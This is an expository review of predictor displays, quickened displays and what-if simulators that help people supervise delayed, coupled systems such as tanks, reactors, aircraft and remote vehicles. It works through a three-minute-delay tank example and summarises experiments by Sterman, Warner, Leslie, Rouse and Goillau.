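# Predictive displays and what-if simulation aids for supervising dynamic systems

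## Why delayed and coupled systems are hard to control

Predictive displays and what-if simulators are aids for controlling slow, changing systems such as chemical plants, furnaces and supply chains. A predictive display shows where the system is heading alongside its current state. A what-if simulator lets the operator try an action on a model before taking it on the real system. Designers have worked on such aids since the 1950s because people control delayed systems badly, even simple ones, and even when every number they need is on the screen.

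The typical user is a plant operator. *Process* (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990) illustrates the job with a simulated distillation column built for research on operator training. Six automatic controllers hold the column's flows, liquid levels and feed temperature at values the operator has chosen. The operator compares the readings with what they should be and steps in when the gap grows too large, either by giving a controller a new target or by switching it off and moving the valve by hand. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and intervenes when needed. The controller can be a simple regulator or an AI system. Because the automation handles normal operation, operators get little practice at the emergencies they are there for. The simulator's screen plots each controller's behaviour over the last 15 minutes but does not predict the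 next 15.

When an operator turns up the heat under a tank, the thermometer does not move at first. The interval between a control action and the first sign of its effect is the dead time. The temperature then climbs gradually towards its new level, and this build-up is the lag. Engineers express lag as a time constant. In the textbook tank of the course notes *Heated Tank* (2006), the temperature has covered about 63% of the distance to its final value after one time constant. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, add a third source of trouble, the late report, where the effect has already happened but the information has not reached the operator. They point out that all three look alike to the operator, because in each case some time passes between acting and learning the result. An operator who sees no change on the thermometer cannot tell from that alone whether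 the cause is dead time, lag or a late report.

Automatic controllers have these problems too. The University of Cambridge has had engineering students control a shower heater automatically, partly to show that a feedback system can become unstable when its measurements arrive late.

Real plants are also coupled, so changing one variable changes others. Adding cold feed to a tank raises the level but also lowers the temperature. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974) describes industrial processes as having many variables whose interactions may be little understood. The operator may therefore not know which side effects to expect.

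### A tank with a three-minute delay

Delay alone is enough to cause trouble, as a very small example shows. Count the tank's temperature in degrees above its starting point, so that it begins at 0, and let the target be 10. Each minute the temperature rises by the heating that the operator ordered three minutes earlier, and a negative order means cooling. There is no lag, no heat loss and no coupling. Once a minute the operator reads the thermometer and orders half the remaining error. In symbols, with T for temperature and u for the order:

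T(t+1) = T(t) + u(t−3), where u(t) = ½ × (10 − T(t))

| Minute | Temperature | Heat on its way from earlier orders | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | −5 |
| 8 | 22.5 | −7.5 | −6.25 |
| 9 | 22.5 | −13.75 | −6.25 |
| 15 | −5 | 10.6 | 7.5 |

The thermometer stays at 0 until minute 3, so the operator orders 5 degrees of heating four times, for a total of 20 degrees when only 10 are needed. At minute 5 the temperature is on target and the operator orders nothing, but the earlier orders will still add 12.5 degrees. The temperature peaks at 22.5 degrees. By then the operator is ordering cooling, but orders too much of that as well, and at minute 15 the tank is 5 degrees colder than at the start. The swings grow, with the next peak close to 28 degrees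 at minute 22.

The rule is sensible. With no dead time, it would raise the temperature to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on up to the target without overshooting. It fails here because it leaves out the heating already ordered. At minute 2 the operator had 10 degrees on order, which was all the tank needed, so the operator should have ordered no more.

Smaller corrections would help a bit. With this dead time, the swings die out if the operator orders less than about 45% of the error each minute, so ordering half is slightly too much. An operator who ordered only a fifth would overshoot by about 2 degrees and then settle, but would take almost nine minutes to reach the target instead of five. Adding the pending heat to the thermometer reading would help more, and a predictor display does this addition for the operator.

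### What people do without an aid

To study whether real people would be this careless, psychologists use microworlds, which are computer simulations of changing systems that participants control. Funke lists simplified factories, medical systems and political processes among them, and explains that they are appealing because they bring something like a real-world task into the laboratory.

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports an experiment that closely resembles the tank. The 49 participants were students, scientists and business executives, including several company presidents. Each ran the industry that makes capital equipment for a simulated economy, and in each of 36 rounds decided how much new equipment the industry should order for itself. Orders arrived after a delay. Demand from outside the industry rose only once, from 450 units to 500.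 Participants could see the value of every variable on the screen, including orders placed but not yet delivered, and were under no time pressure.

The score was the average gap between the production required and the capacity to produce it. A perfect player would have scored 19. The participants averaged 591, or 31 times that. Without one disastrous trial, the average is still 432. Only four people got the system back into balance before the end.

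Sterman then fitted a rule to each person's orders, in which they replace what wears out, order some fraction of the remaining gap, and adjust for what is already on order. The average fraction was 0.55, close to the tank operator's half. In 27 of the 49 trials, the weight on pending orders was zero or not statistically distinguishable from it, and Sterman concludes that most people ignored pending orders entirely. That is a little strong, since 36 decisions are few for estimating a weight, and the average weight across all participants was 0.40. But people who gave pending orders less weight did score worse, as did people who ordered a larger fraction of the gap. Sterman gives controlling the temperature of an industrial process as another example of this kind of task.

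Coupling made this economy harder to control. Making equipment takes equipment, so each order the players placed to relieve a shortage also added to demand and deepened the shortage for a while. When Sterman simulated the average player's rule on a computer, the system cycled much as it had with human players, but with that link cut it settled quickly without oscillating. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) used a task with this kind of link. Each action also affected the disturbance the person was trying to correct, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of that effect.

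Coupling does not always make a system harder to control. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, Hsiao and Richardson's review of 33 experiments published from 1978 to 1997, mentions a simulated welfare administration that people controlled better when its parts interacted. Hsiao and Richardson attribute this to interactions that damp errors instead of amplifying them, but nobody had replicated the result.

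In *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments*, Größler and Strohhecker tested whether people handle delays better in a physical task, which is closer to everyday life, than in an artificial computer game. They paid 71 business students to fill a beaker to a mark at 98 ml by pouring red water through a funnel, as quickly and exactly as they could. The water in the funnel corresponds to the heat already ordered, except that here everyone can see it. On average, people did no better than in comparable tasks on a computer or on paper. The idea came from an alcohol simulator by Moxnes and Jensen, in which high-school students aimed for a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre. They overshot by 21% on average with a stomach delay of 4 minutes, and by 86% with a delay of 22 minutes.

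People find crude ways of coping. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight simulated forest fires, some of which needed one fire unit and some four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the small fires and 4.2 to the large ones. They had learned to send plenty of units quickly, without really learning how long things took. This works tolerably for fires, where overdoing it wastes only a few units and the player can watch them travel across the map, but it is a mistake in the tank. Earlier experiments with the same microworld found that people had considerable problems with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because people have to infer those delays and cannot see them.

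### Why seeing the results is not enough

Information about results alone, such as the cost or error of the last decision, often fails to improve people's control of a system. Psychologists call this information outcome feedback. Hsiao and Richardson cite experiments in which people who saw their results did about as well as fixed computer rules that received no feedback. One possible reason is that, in a system with a delay, the latest result reflects an earlier decision. In the tank example, the error is zero at minute 5, even though the operator has just set up an overshoot of 12.5 degrees.

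Delayed systems can be hard to control even when people know how outside conditions are likely to vary. In the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which players order stock from one another and wait for deliveries, orders typically swing more widely at each stage from the retailer back to the factory. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, found that the swings persisted when every player knew the distribution of customer demand.

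Almost all the experiments on practice in Hsiao and Richardson's review found that it improved performance. Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* shows that people can learn to count what they have already ordered. Twenty people played the beer game 20 times each, and their average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half the players thought aloud in those games, and their mentions of deliveries still on the way rose from 2.1 to 6.6, while remarks that looked ahead rose from 0.5 to 7.

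But this took 1,040 decisions, in games where the delays stayed much the same and the computer players in the other roles passed demand along without exaggerating it. An operator facing a rare upset in a slow plant gets far less practice. Fu and Gonzalez also found that what the display shows can matter before any practice. When they removed the irrelevant figures from the screen, a new group's average cost in the first game was 218 instead of 372.

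### Four questions an aid can answer

Skilled controllers seem to look ahead without being told to. In the classic laboratory task, people must bring a bath of water to a set temperature and hold it there. Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak (1986), in *Acquisition of Process Control Skills*, simulated this task with up to four baths at once. As their operators gained experience, they made fewer control actions and relied more on open-loop control, acting on what they expected the water to do instead of waiting for each reading. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, cites a similar finding by Brehmer that the best players of a firefighting game planned by inferring future states of the fire.

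Designers have tried to give everyone else that foresight in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by the question each helps the operator answer. In the tank example, the thermometer reads 10 at minute 5 and everything appears fine.

A predictor display shows a system's computed future course beside its present state. Here it would show the temperature climbing to 22.5, whether or not the operator had thought to ask where it was going.

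A what-if simulator computes the result of a proposed action, such as cooling by 10 degrees now, before any real valve moves. The operator has to propose the action, so one who doesn't suspect a problem may never run the simulation.

Feedforward information is advice or task knowledge given before a decision, in answer to the question "What should I know before I start?" For the tank, it could be one sentence explaining that heat takes three minutes to arrive, so operators should subtract what they have already ordered before ordering more.

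Cognitive feedback is information about how a system's variables relate to one another and to the person's own decisions. For example, a chart could match each order with the temperature change three minutes later. This could show the operator that the orders have been based on the thermometer reading and have ignored the heat still on its way, but the operator would still have to work out what the temperature will do next.

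## How a predictor display works

A predictor display shows the operator where the plant is heading. It contains a computer model of the plant that runs much faster than the plant does. Sensors measure the plant's present state, and the computer starts the model from those values. The model runs ahead, based on an assumption about how the operator will use the controls, and the display draws the predicted path beside the current reading. The computer then discards that run, takes fresh measurements and starts again.

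Clark, Banks and colleagues, in *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, quote a worked example from Kelley, who introduced the instrument in 1958. The computer restarts the model 50 times a second, so each run lasts 0.02 seconds. The model runs 500 times as fast as the real system, and 500 × 0.02 gives 10 seconds of future. Kelley's exact figure is 9.98 seconds, presumably because the real system has itself moved on by 0.02 seconds when the run ends. In a later version, which Goillau (1978), in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, reproduces, each restart takes 0.001 seconds, and the path reaches only 9.5 seconds ahead. In general:

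prediction span = speed-up × (length of a cycle − time spent restarting)

At a given computing speed, looking further ahead means fewer new predictions per second. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, explains that slow repetition makes the predicted path flicker and adds a lag, because the operator sees a prediction from an old starting point. This mattered for aircraft, given the electronics of the 1960s. For a tank that takes minutes to respond, a new prediction every few seconds would be enough.

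In the early 1950s, before the predictor display existed, Ziebolz and Paynter proposed a computer with two time scales for fully automatic control. One model kept pace with the real system while a second ran faster to predict its path, and an automatic controller corrected any gap between the predicted path and the desired one. Kelley kept the fast model but replaced the automatic controller with a person. Goillau sees the person's flexibility as the advantage, since an operator could not overrule an automatic system of that kind.

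Clark and colleagues proposed such a display for the water level in a boiling water reactor. The present is in the middle of the screen, with the last 40 seconds to the left and the next 40 to the right. If the level is sinking slowly and the operator turns up the feedwater too far, the right-hand curve swings away at once, and the operator can ease off before the real level responds. Without the forecast, the operator has to adjust, wait for a trend to emerge and adjust again. Clark and colleagues reported no trial of the display.

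### Extrapolating from the readings alone

The cheapest kind of prediction needs no model of the plant. The computer takes the current reading and its rates of change, and assumes that they carry on. The formula is a Taylor series. For a temperature T and a prediction span of h minutes, it runs:

T(t+h) ≈ T(t) + h × T′(t) + (h²/2) × T″(t) + …

Here T′ is the rate at which the temperature is changing, and T″ is the rate at which T′ is changing. The West German researchers Bernotat and Widlok used this method to stabilise and guide aircraft, where the display has to predict only a short way ahead.

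A thermometer measures T but not its rates of change, so the computer has to estimate T′ by subtracting one reading from the next. This combines the errors of both readings, and the computer then multiplies the result by h. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 degrees either way and the computer reads it once a minute. The first two terms of a three-minute prediction equal four times the latest reading minus three times the one before, so measurement error alone can make the prediction wrong by up to 0.7 degrees. Estimating T″ takes a third reading, and including that term raises the possible error to 2.5 degrees.

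Reading the thermometer more often makes this worse. If the computer compares readings six seconds apart, the two-term prediction can be off by 6.1 degrees, because the same reading error is divided by a much shorter interval. Averaging over many readings makes the forecast steadier, but the rate it uses is then out of date.

Dead time is a bigger problem. At minute 3 of the unaided run in the tank example, the thermometer has shown 0 four times in a row. Every rate is zero, so the series predicts that the tank will still be at 0 at minute 6, but it will be at 15. A minute later, the first two terms give a prediction of 20 degrees for minute 7, which happens to be right, but adding the third term raises it to 42.5.

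A predictor with a model of the tank avoids both difficulties. The computer records the orders and forecasts the temperature by taking the thermometer reading and adding the effect of heat still on its way. This calculation doesn't use a rate of change, so an error of 0.1 degrees in the reading remains an error of 0.1 degrees in the forecast. Most real systems are harder to forecast. A ship has momentum, for instance, so a model of it needs the ship's starting speed as well as its position, and any noise in the speed measurement goes into the forecast.

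Bernotat and Widlok also described a more elaborate predictor whose model includes outside influences that designers can program in advance. Goillau thinks most practical uses can do without this, because each restart of the prediction accounts for the last disturbance's effect on the plant. However, the forecast still leaves out disturbances that haven't happened yet. Clark and colleagues are more cautious about nuclear plants, where power, temperature, flow and liquid level affect one another.

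### The tank with a correct predictor

Now give the tank's operator a display that shows the temperature three minutes ahead, computed from a correct model. The operator follows the same rule as before, but takes the error from the predicted temperature instead of the thermometer. With P for the prediction:

P(t) = T(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2) + u(t−3), and u(t) = ½ × (10 − P(t))

| Minute | Temperature | Heat on its way from earlier orders | Predicted temperature in three minutes | New order |
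|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.38 | 9.38 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.19 | 9.69 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 8.75 | 1.09 | 9.84 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 9.38 | 0.55 | 9.92 | 0.04 |

From minute 4 the thermometer reads 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.4, and it never goes above 10. Without the display, the first peak was 22.5. In a tank with no dead time, the same rule would produce the same temperatures three minutes earlier.

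With the predictor display, the operator orders another 4.4 degrees at minutes 1 to 3, instead of the 15 ordered without it, and all the orders together approach the 10 degrees that the tank needs. The tank itself is no faster, and the thermometer still shows no change for the first three minutes.

A correct predictor also lets the operator safely make larger corrections. The operator could order all 10 degrees at minute 0, see the predicted temperature reach 10 a minute later, order nothing more, and have the tank on target at minute 4.

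### How far ahead to look, and on what assumption

In the tank, the prediction span must be at least as long as the dead time. A display that predicted only two minutes ahead would still show 0 at minute 1, because the effect of the first order would not have reached the thermometer by minute 3. The operator would then order another 5 degrees.

The same reasoning appears in Sperry Gyroscope Company's *Research in Predictive Instrumentation for Manual Control* (1963), an interim report on aircraft displays. If an aircraft takes two seconds to respond, a one-second prediction is useless because the pilot can't change the predicted outcome. Predicting beyond the time available for the manoeuvre is also pointless. Sperry's engineers suggested making the prediction span a fixed share of that time, such as 3 seconds for a 10-second manoeuvre and 9 seconds for a 30-second one.

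Warner cites a submarine simulation in which Kelley let the subjects set the prediction span themselves, and they shortened it as the submarine went faster. Warner takes this as a hint that, for some vehicles, the span may be better measured in distance than in time. A predicted path that is too long can distract the operator with information that doesn't help with the decision.

The further ahead the predicted path extends, the more it depends on what the operator does next. Past orders already determine the tank's temperature for the next three minutes, but after that the computer has to assume what the operator will order. Suppose the operator orders 5 degrees at minute 0. If the computer assumes the same order every minute, the predicted temperature passes 10 after minute 5 and reaches 35 by minute 10. If it assumes no further orders, the path levels off at 5. Each prediction is correct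 under its own assumption, but an operator who doesn't know which assumption the computer is using could draw the wrong conclusion.

Designers have tried several assumptions about how the operator will move the control. The simplest, used by Goillau, is that the control stays where it is. This is easy to understand but can be unrealistic over a long span, because the operator will normally keep adjusting the control. Another is that the operator returns the control to neutral after a short delay. Kelley found this better in the submarine task than the other simple assumptions he tried.

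Sperry's engineers planned to show several paths at once. Two of the paths would show where the aircraft would go if the pilot pushed the stick hard over to one side or the other and kept it there. These two paths mark the limits of what the aircraft can do. If the desired course lies outside them, no movement of the stick will get the aircraft there in time. For the tank, the equivalent would be one curve with the heater on full and one with the cooling on full.

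Under supervisory control, the assumption must also cover the automatic controller. Warner mentions a simulation by Sweeney, Todd and Heaton in which pilots monitored a terrain-following autopilot. The predictor improved on conventional displays, provided its model included the autopilot's behaviour.

### Trying a control on-line or off-line

With an on-line predictor, every movement of the control goes to the real system and the model at the same time. The operator adjusts the control until the predicted path looks right. The drawback is that the real system also receives the rejected attempts. If an operator orders 20 degrees of heating just to see the curve, that heat is already on its way to the tank.

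An off-line predictor is a small what-if simulator built into the controls. It connects the control to the model alone, so the operator can try different settings, watch the predicted path and then press a switch to send the chosen setting to the real system. Clark and colleagues point out that the operator needs at least a few seconds to spare, so on-line use is better when doing nothing for a moment would be dangerous. Warner reports that in McCoy and Frost's simulated spacecraft rendezvous, people used 16% to 30% less fuel with off-line prediction than with on-line prediction.

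Warner compared the two in a simpler task, in which subjects moved a point of light that behaved like a puck on ice. The stick could push it left or right at full strength, or let it coast. Subjects had to bring the point to a centre line as quickly as possible and keep it there. The fastest way is to push towards the line, reverse the push at the right moment to brake, and let go on arrival.

The hard part is deciding when to reverse the acceleration. Suppose a puck starts at rest 25 metres from the line and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. To stop it on the line, the player has to reverse the acceleration after 5 seconds, when the puck is halfway there. If the player reverses half a second late, the puck is moving faster and has less room to stop, so it overshoots by 5.25 metres.

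The ordinary display showed only the point. The on-line predictor added the point's predicted path for the next seven seconds, redrawn 30 times a second, and subjects flicked the stick back and forth until the path just touched the centre line. With the off-line version, which Warner calls exploratory prediction, they reversed the stick early, which at first changed only the predicted path. When that path touched the line, they squeezed a trigger to reverse the real push.

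With the off-line predictor, people timed the reversal about equally well regardless of the system's response speed or starting conditions. The on-line predictor was nearly as good. With the ordinary display, performance varied more and generally got worse as people had to predict further ahead in their heads. Warner concludes that predictors are potentially useful when a task demands a lot of information processing and the operator has to look some way ahead. However, the experiment favored the predictors, because the task had only one dimension and Warner chose a span and a redrawing rate that would not hold performance back. He also wanted further studies comparing predictors with displays that show the operator what to do.

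### Aiding and quickening

Aiding, one of two related techniques from the same period, changes the control but not the display. A single movement of an aided control changes both the position and the speed of whatever it drives. Aiding was first used in gunnery, to keep a gun turning with a steadily moving target. Clark and colleagues explain that it works much less well for systems with a lot of inertia, and that too much aiding makes these systems jerk.

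Quickening changes the display. The computer adds the rates of change to the variable itself and shows the operator the total, so that the needle responds sooner than the real system does. For a variable x, the quickened signal is

q = x + a × x′ + b × x″

where the designer chooses the weights a and b. Birmingham and Taylor, who described the technique in 1954, thought a person in a control system "is best when doing least". With a quickened display, the operator only has to keep the needle on the target.

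If the tank's designer sets a at three minutes and b at zero, the quickened needle points to 25 at minute 5 of the unaided run, when the temperature is 10 degrees and rising by 5 degrees a minute. The first two terms of the Taylor series give the same number for the temperature three minutes later. An operator who wants the temperature at 10 correctly orders cooling. A predictor display would show both the current 10 degrees and the predicted 25, while the quickened display shows only the 25. The quickened display also has the same problem with dead time, since its needle cannot move until the thermometer does.

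Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, explains why a quickened display can be dangerous. A quickened needle looks just like an ordinary one and gives the true value whenever the system is at rest, so people easily confuse the two. A pilot pulling up to clear a mountain might see the quickened marker reach the desired position and think the aircraft has turned far enough when it hasn't.

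Neal tested whether adding the true position to a quickened display would help. Eighteen pilots used a joystick to make a sluggish marker follow a moving target on a screen. They used a display of the marker's true position, a quickened display, and one that showed both. After two minutes of tracking, the quickened and combined displays gave the best results. After ten minutes, the combined display was best and the quickened display was worst.

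One plausible reason is that the pilots were learning to judge the marker's speed without the help of quickening, while the quickened display still hid the true error. A brief trial would have missed this. The experiment used trained pilots and only one strength of quickening, so the displays might rank differently with another setting.

A quickened display also doesn't show when the task will be finished. Sperry's engineers noted this problem with flight directors, cockpit instruments that combine position and rates of change into a command for the pilot to follow. A pilot can follow the command perfectly and still reach the right course too late. Sperry therefore planned to combine the director with a predictor, which would draw the path the aircraft would take if the pilot obeyed the director. If that path would reach the course too late, the pilot could adjust the director's settings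 to get there sooner.

Goillau says that experiments have shown true predictors to be reliably better than quickened displays. Clark and colleagues, however, describe a submarine study that found no difference in steering accuracy between a predictor, a quickened display and two other displays. The predictor was better only when people had to dodge a homing torpedo. That fits what the two kinds of display offer, since dodging a torpedo depends on knowing where the submarine will be, while steering a set course mostly requires the right correction. Goillau also notes that nobody had compared a predictor with a much simpler display of the vehicle's present speed and direction.

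### Driving with a delay of 2.6 seconds

Remote driving on the moon gave engineers a clear use for prediction. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so a driver on Earth sees the effect of turning the wheel about 2.6 seconds later. Adams had shown in 1961 and 1962 that people drive poorly with such delays. Drivers steering a small robot vehicle at less than 2 miles an hour were on target 98% of the time with no delay, 55% with a one-second delay and 25% with a two-second delay.

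Braisted then built a predictor for the task and tried it on a vehicle that people steered around a chalk course on a football field. A marker on the television picture showed drivers where the vehicle would be once all the steering commands already sent had taken effect. Braisted concluded that people could drive nearly as well with the delay and the predictor as without a delay.

Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested the same kind of predictor more thoroughly on a simulator. The road was a printed strip of paper, and drivers saw it on a television screen. The computer worked out the marker's position by adding up the movement in each direction over the last 2.6 seconds of commands:

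sideways = ∫ V sin θ ds, forwards = ∫ V cos θ ds, from s = t − 2.6 to s = t

V is the vehicle's speed and θ is the direction the driver had commanded. The prediction accounts for pending steering commands, just as the tank prediction accounts for pending heat. The prediction span equals the delay, so placing the marker requires no assumption about what the driver will do next. At 5 miles an hour, the marker is about 19 feet ahead of the vehicle.

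Thirty people, aged 19 to 47, each made 48 runs, one for each combination of four speeds (2 to 5 miles an hour), four kinds of motion (a steady view, rolling, pitching, and rolling with pitching) and three conditions (no delay, delay alone, and delay with the predictor). Each run lasted 90 seconds, and only the last 60 counted. Everyone practised beforehand, and the order of runs was random for each person.

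The predictor helped in all 16 combinations of speed and motion. Without it, the variance of the drivers' position on the road was 1.26 to 2.97 times as large. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the predictor reduced the typical error in position by about 11% to 42%.

But it came nowhere near removing the effect of the delay. On flat ground, typical errors compared with driving without delay were as follows:

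| Speed (miles per hour) | Delay, no predictor | Delay with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 times as large | 3.9 times as large |
| 3 | 7.1 times as large | 4.1 times as large |
| 4 | 9.5 times as large | 6.7 times as large |
| 5 | 11.2 times as large | 6.7 times as large |

Across all the terrains, errors with the predictor were between 2 and 10 times as large as with no delay, which is hard to reconcile with Braisted's conclusion. The marker's position was calculated without accounting for rolling and pitching. This may have misled drivers on rough ground, but it does not explain the results on flat ground.

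Leslie and colleagues report more than 99% confidence in the improvement for every condition. That confidence is too high for the smallest differences. Each test used more than 400 measurements from 30 people, but successive positions of the same vehicle on the same road are closely related, so they carry less information than 400 independent measurements would. Still, the improvement appeared at every speed and on every terrain, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

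Most drivers felt that the predictor gave them little or no help, and very few thought it a significant aid. The experimenters had told them to keep the marker on the road and ignore the vehicle's actual position. Leslie and colleagues suggest that people became frustrated when they couldn't hold the marker steady, even though they were steering better on average, and blamed the predictor because driving was still harder than without a delay. Nobody checked how much the drivers used the predictor. The drivers could see several seconds of road ahead, so they could have steered by that alone.

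### One aircraft or three

An air traffic controller has a similar problem because an aircraft takes time to respond to an instruction. Rouse (1970), in *An Application of Predictor Displays to Air Traffic Control Problems*, simulated the approach to an airport on two analogue computers, one to compute how the aircraft moved and the other to predict and draw their paths.

In the first experiment, five people each made 96 runs guiding one aircraft to the start of its descent to the runway, with three lengths of prediction. In the second, three people each made 160 runs guiding three aircraft at once, putting them in a set order and keeping the right distance between them. The second experiment had two display conditions, which Goillau describes as a 20-second prediction and no prediction.

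The predictor significantly improved performance on the easier tasks but not on the more difficult ones. It reduced errors but did not help people finish sooner, which Rouse attributes to the limits on how fast an aircraft can turn and change speed. A prediction that was too long could slow people down because it showed more than they needed.

People generally learned faster with the predictor, but its advantage shrank as they gained experience. Kelley and colleagues had argued in 1966 that this should happen. In their account, an operator learns to control a system by building a mental model of it. A predictor helps by showing at once where each action will lead, so it adds less as the operator's own model improves. If they are right, predictors may be more useful in training than in everyday work, although Clark and colleagues expect them to keep helping experienced operators with systems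 too complex to master.

Rouse offers a different reason for the result with three aircraft. Subjects often found the harder tasks taxing, and Rouse suggests that people under enough strain fall back on intuition and disregard the display. But with only three subjects, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The display showed where each aircraft was going, but in the harder task the controller still had to choose the order, spot conflicts and decide which aircraft to deal with first. Rouse thought that a digital computer might have to make some of those decisions before predictor displays could be generally useful in air traffic control.

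## Predictor displays in process control

Chemical plants respond slowly, so they ought to suit a predictor display, but nearly all the early experiments were on aircraft, submarines and spacecraft. When Goillau surveyed the field in 1978, the process industries had several plans for predictors but very few working examples. British Gas was developing a program to forecast the state of its supply grid 24 hours ahead, and in 1975 expected to need five years to finish it. British Steel was working on displays for steelmaking. In their 1975 review, Smith and Kennedy had found no documented case of a predictor in everyday use in any field.

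Goillau ran three continuous-control experiments. In the first, one kind of predictor worsened people's performance. The third used a real vessel and experienced operators, and a similar kind of predictor apparently raised profits by 73%.

### A simulated reactor

Sixteen students and research workers ran a simulated chemical reactor, a tank in which incoming liquid reacts and leaves as product. They used three sliders to control the flow in, the flow out and the heating or cooling. The reactor produced the most when it was full and at 50 degrees, and nothing below 25 degrees or above 75. Each trial lasted five minutes, and the score was the total product.

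A predictor extended the temperature reading one minute into the future. One version, a Taylor series predictor, fitted a curve through the last three readings. The other, which Goillau called the perfect predictor, ran the simulation itself in fast time. Every participant worked with each predictor and without one. Half the participants had practised with a predictor beforehand. For half of each group, the temperature of the incoming liquid varied randomly by up to 10 degrees in either direction.

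People made significantly less product with the Taylor predictor than with no predictor at all. It had no smoothing, so small fluctuations in the readings moved the predicted path up and down. All the participants disliked it because it "swung about erratically and served only to confuse". One of them coped by imagining a trend line through the middle of the swings. The Taylor predictor performed worst even though participants always used it second or third, when practice should have helped them.

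Overall, people did no better with the perfect predictor than without one. On average, they did better with it when disturbances made the incoming temperature vary, and worse when the temperature was steady. The largest gain was about 4.5% more output, among people who had practised with a predictor and faced the disturbances. But the interaction between predictor and disturbances was not significant, so this pattern may be due to chance.

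A sensible explanation is that, without disturbances, the temperature drifted down towards 50 on its own once the reaction had started, and several participants said they didn't need any help.

The predictor also showed the wrong variable. The score was the amount of product, and two participants asked for a forecast of the production rate instead. Goillau suspects that a predictor helps most when it shows the quantity the operator is trying to improve. Several people also used the perfect predictor as an overflow warning, which nobody had intended, because its path became slightly uneven just before the tank overflowed.

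### Two meters and a cheap predictor

Goillau removed the chemistry from the second experiment. Fifteen students had to keep two pointers between 45 and 55 on scales from 0 to 100, and could see only one pointer at a time. A random disturbance, which changed about every ten seconds, pushed the pointers off course. The pointers responded slowly for one group of five students, moderately for another and quickly for the third. Each student did 21 five-minute trials, some without a predictor, covering three levels of disturbance, both kinds of predictor and prediction spans of 5, 15 and 30 seconds.

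This time both predictors helped. The average time outside the limits fell by up to 40% with the Taylor predictor and up to 70% with the perfect one. People did almost equally well with either when the pointers were slow and the span was long enough, but the perfect predictor was clearly better when the pointers were faster.

People also used the controls differently with the two predictors. Without a predictor, they tended to throw the slider from one end to the other. They made small adjustments around the middle with the perfect predictor and much larger movements with the Taylor predictor, even when they kept the pointers within the limits just as well.

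The mathematics of the task explains the difference. The computer integrated the push on each pointer three times to get its position, so the third derivative of the position was K × (u − d). Here u is the slider setting, d is the disturbance and K is how strongly the pointer responds. If the push stays the same for h seconds, the position y at the end of that time is:

y(t+h) = y(t) + h × y′(t) + (h²/2) × y″(t) + (h³/6) × K × (u − d)

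The Taylor predictor used only the first three terms, and the slider's effect appears in the fourth. When someone moved the slider, the perfect predictor's path bent at once, but the Taylor path didn't change until the pointer had built up some acceleration. People who saw no effect could easily push further, and Goillau found that they often moved the slider to its extremes as they lost control. The tank's operator made the same mistake at minutes 1 to 3, but without a predictor on the screen.

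The term missing from the Taylor predictor also contains the disturbance, which is probably why the level of disturbance made no significant difference to people using it. With the perfect predictor, performance got worse as the disturbances grew, especially when the path was long. If the computer assumes the current disturbance will continue, the factor h³ means that a change in the disturbance moves the predicted position 27 times as far at 30 seconds as at 10.

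With the fastest pointers, the best span for the perfect predictor fell from about 23 seconds under small disturbances to 15 and then about 10 seconds as the disturbances increased. Participants complained that the later part of the predicted path was misleading, so an accurate model does not always justify a long forecast. For slow pointers, a longer Taylor prediction was better.

Goillau took the Taylor predictor's rates of change directly from the simulation, so they contained none of the noise that had spoiled the same method in the reactor. The rates would be noisy in a plant, but he expected ordinary smoothing to solve this.

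Seven people preferred the perfect predictor to the Taylor version, and three noticed no difference. Five preferred the Taylor version because it moved more slowly and gave them time to react, although this slowness made it worse for control.

### A real vessel with experienced operators

The third experiment used a 90-gallon vessel that Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain had built for research on process operators. The pumps, valves and heating coils were real, but water replaced the chemicals. A computer calculated the reaction and warmed the vessel through a second coil to imitate the heat the reaction would have given off.

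The operators had to add reactant while keeping the temperature within 5 degrees of 60 °C and adding caustic to keep the pH within 1 unit of 7. Then they heated the batch to 75 °C for five minutes, cooled it and emptied the vessel.

The system was coupled, since adding reactant changed both temperature and pH. Earlier research at the laboratory had found that even experienced operators seldom acted ahead of events. They treated each control as separate and its side effects as outside disturbances.

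Goillau's predictor display was a four-pen recorder. One pen drew the current reading, and the others drew the values expected 10, 20 and 30 seconds later. Each prediction was a straight-line extrapolation based on the smoothed rate of change. The pens lined up when the variable was steady and spread apart when it drifted.

Four operators used the recorder for temperature and four others for pH. Each also ran batches without it. Equipment problems and the shift system left between two and six valid runs for each operator in each condition.

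With temperature prediction, the mean profit per batch rose from £80 to £138, and the share of the ingredients converted into product rose by 1.8 percentage points. The temperature also varied less, with a standard deviation about half a degree lower, although that difference narrowly missed significance. With pH prediction, the rise in mean profit from £70 to £78 was not significant, and two of the four operators made less money with the recorder than without it.

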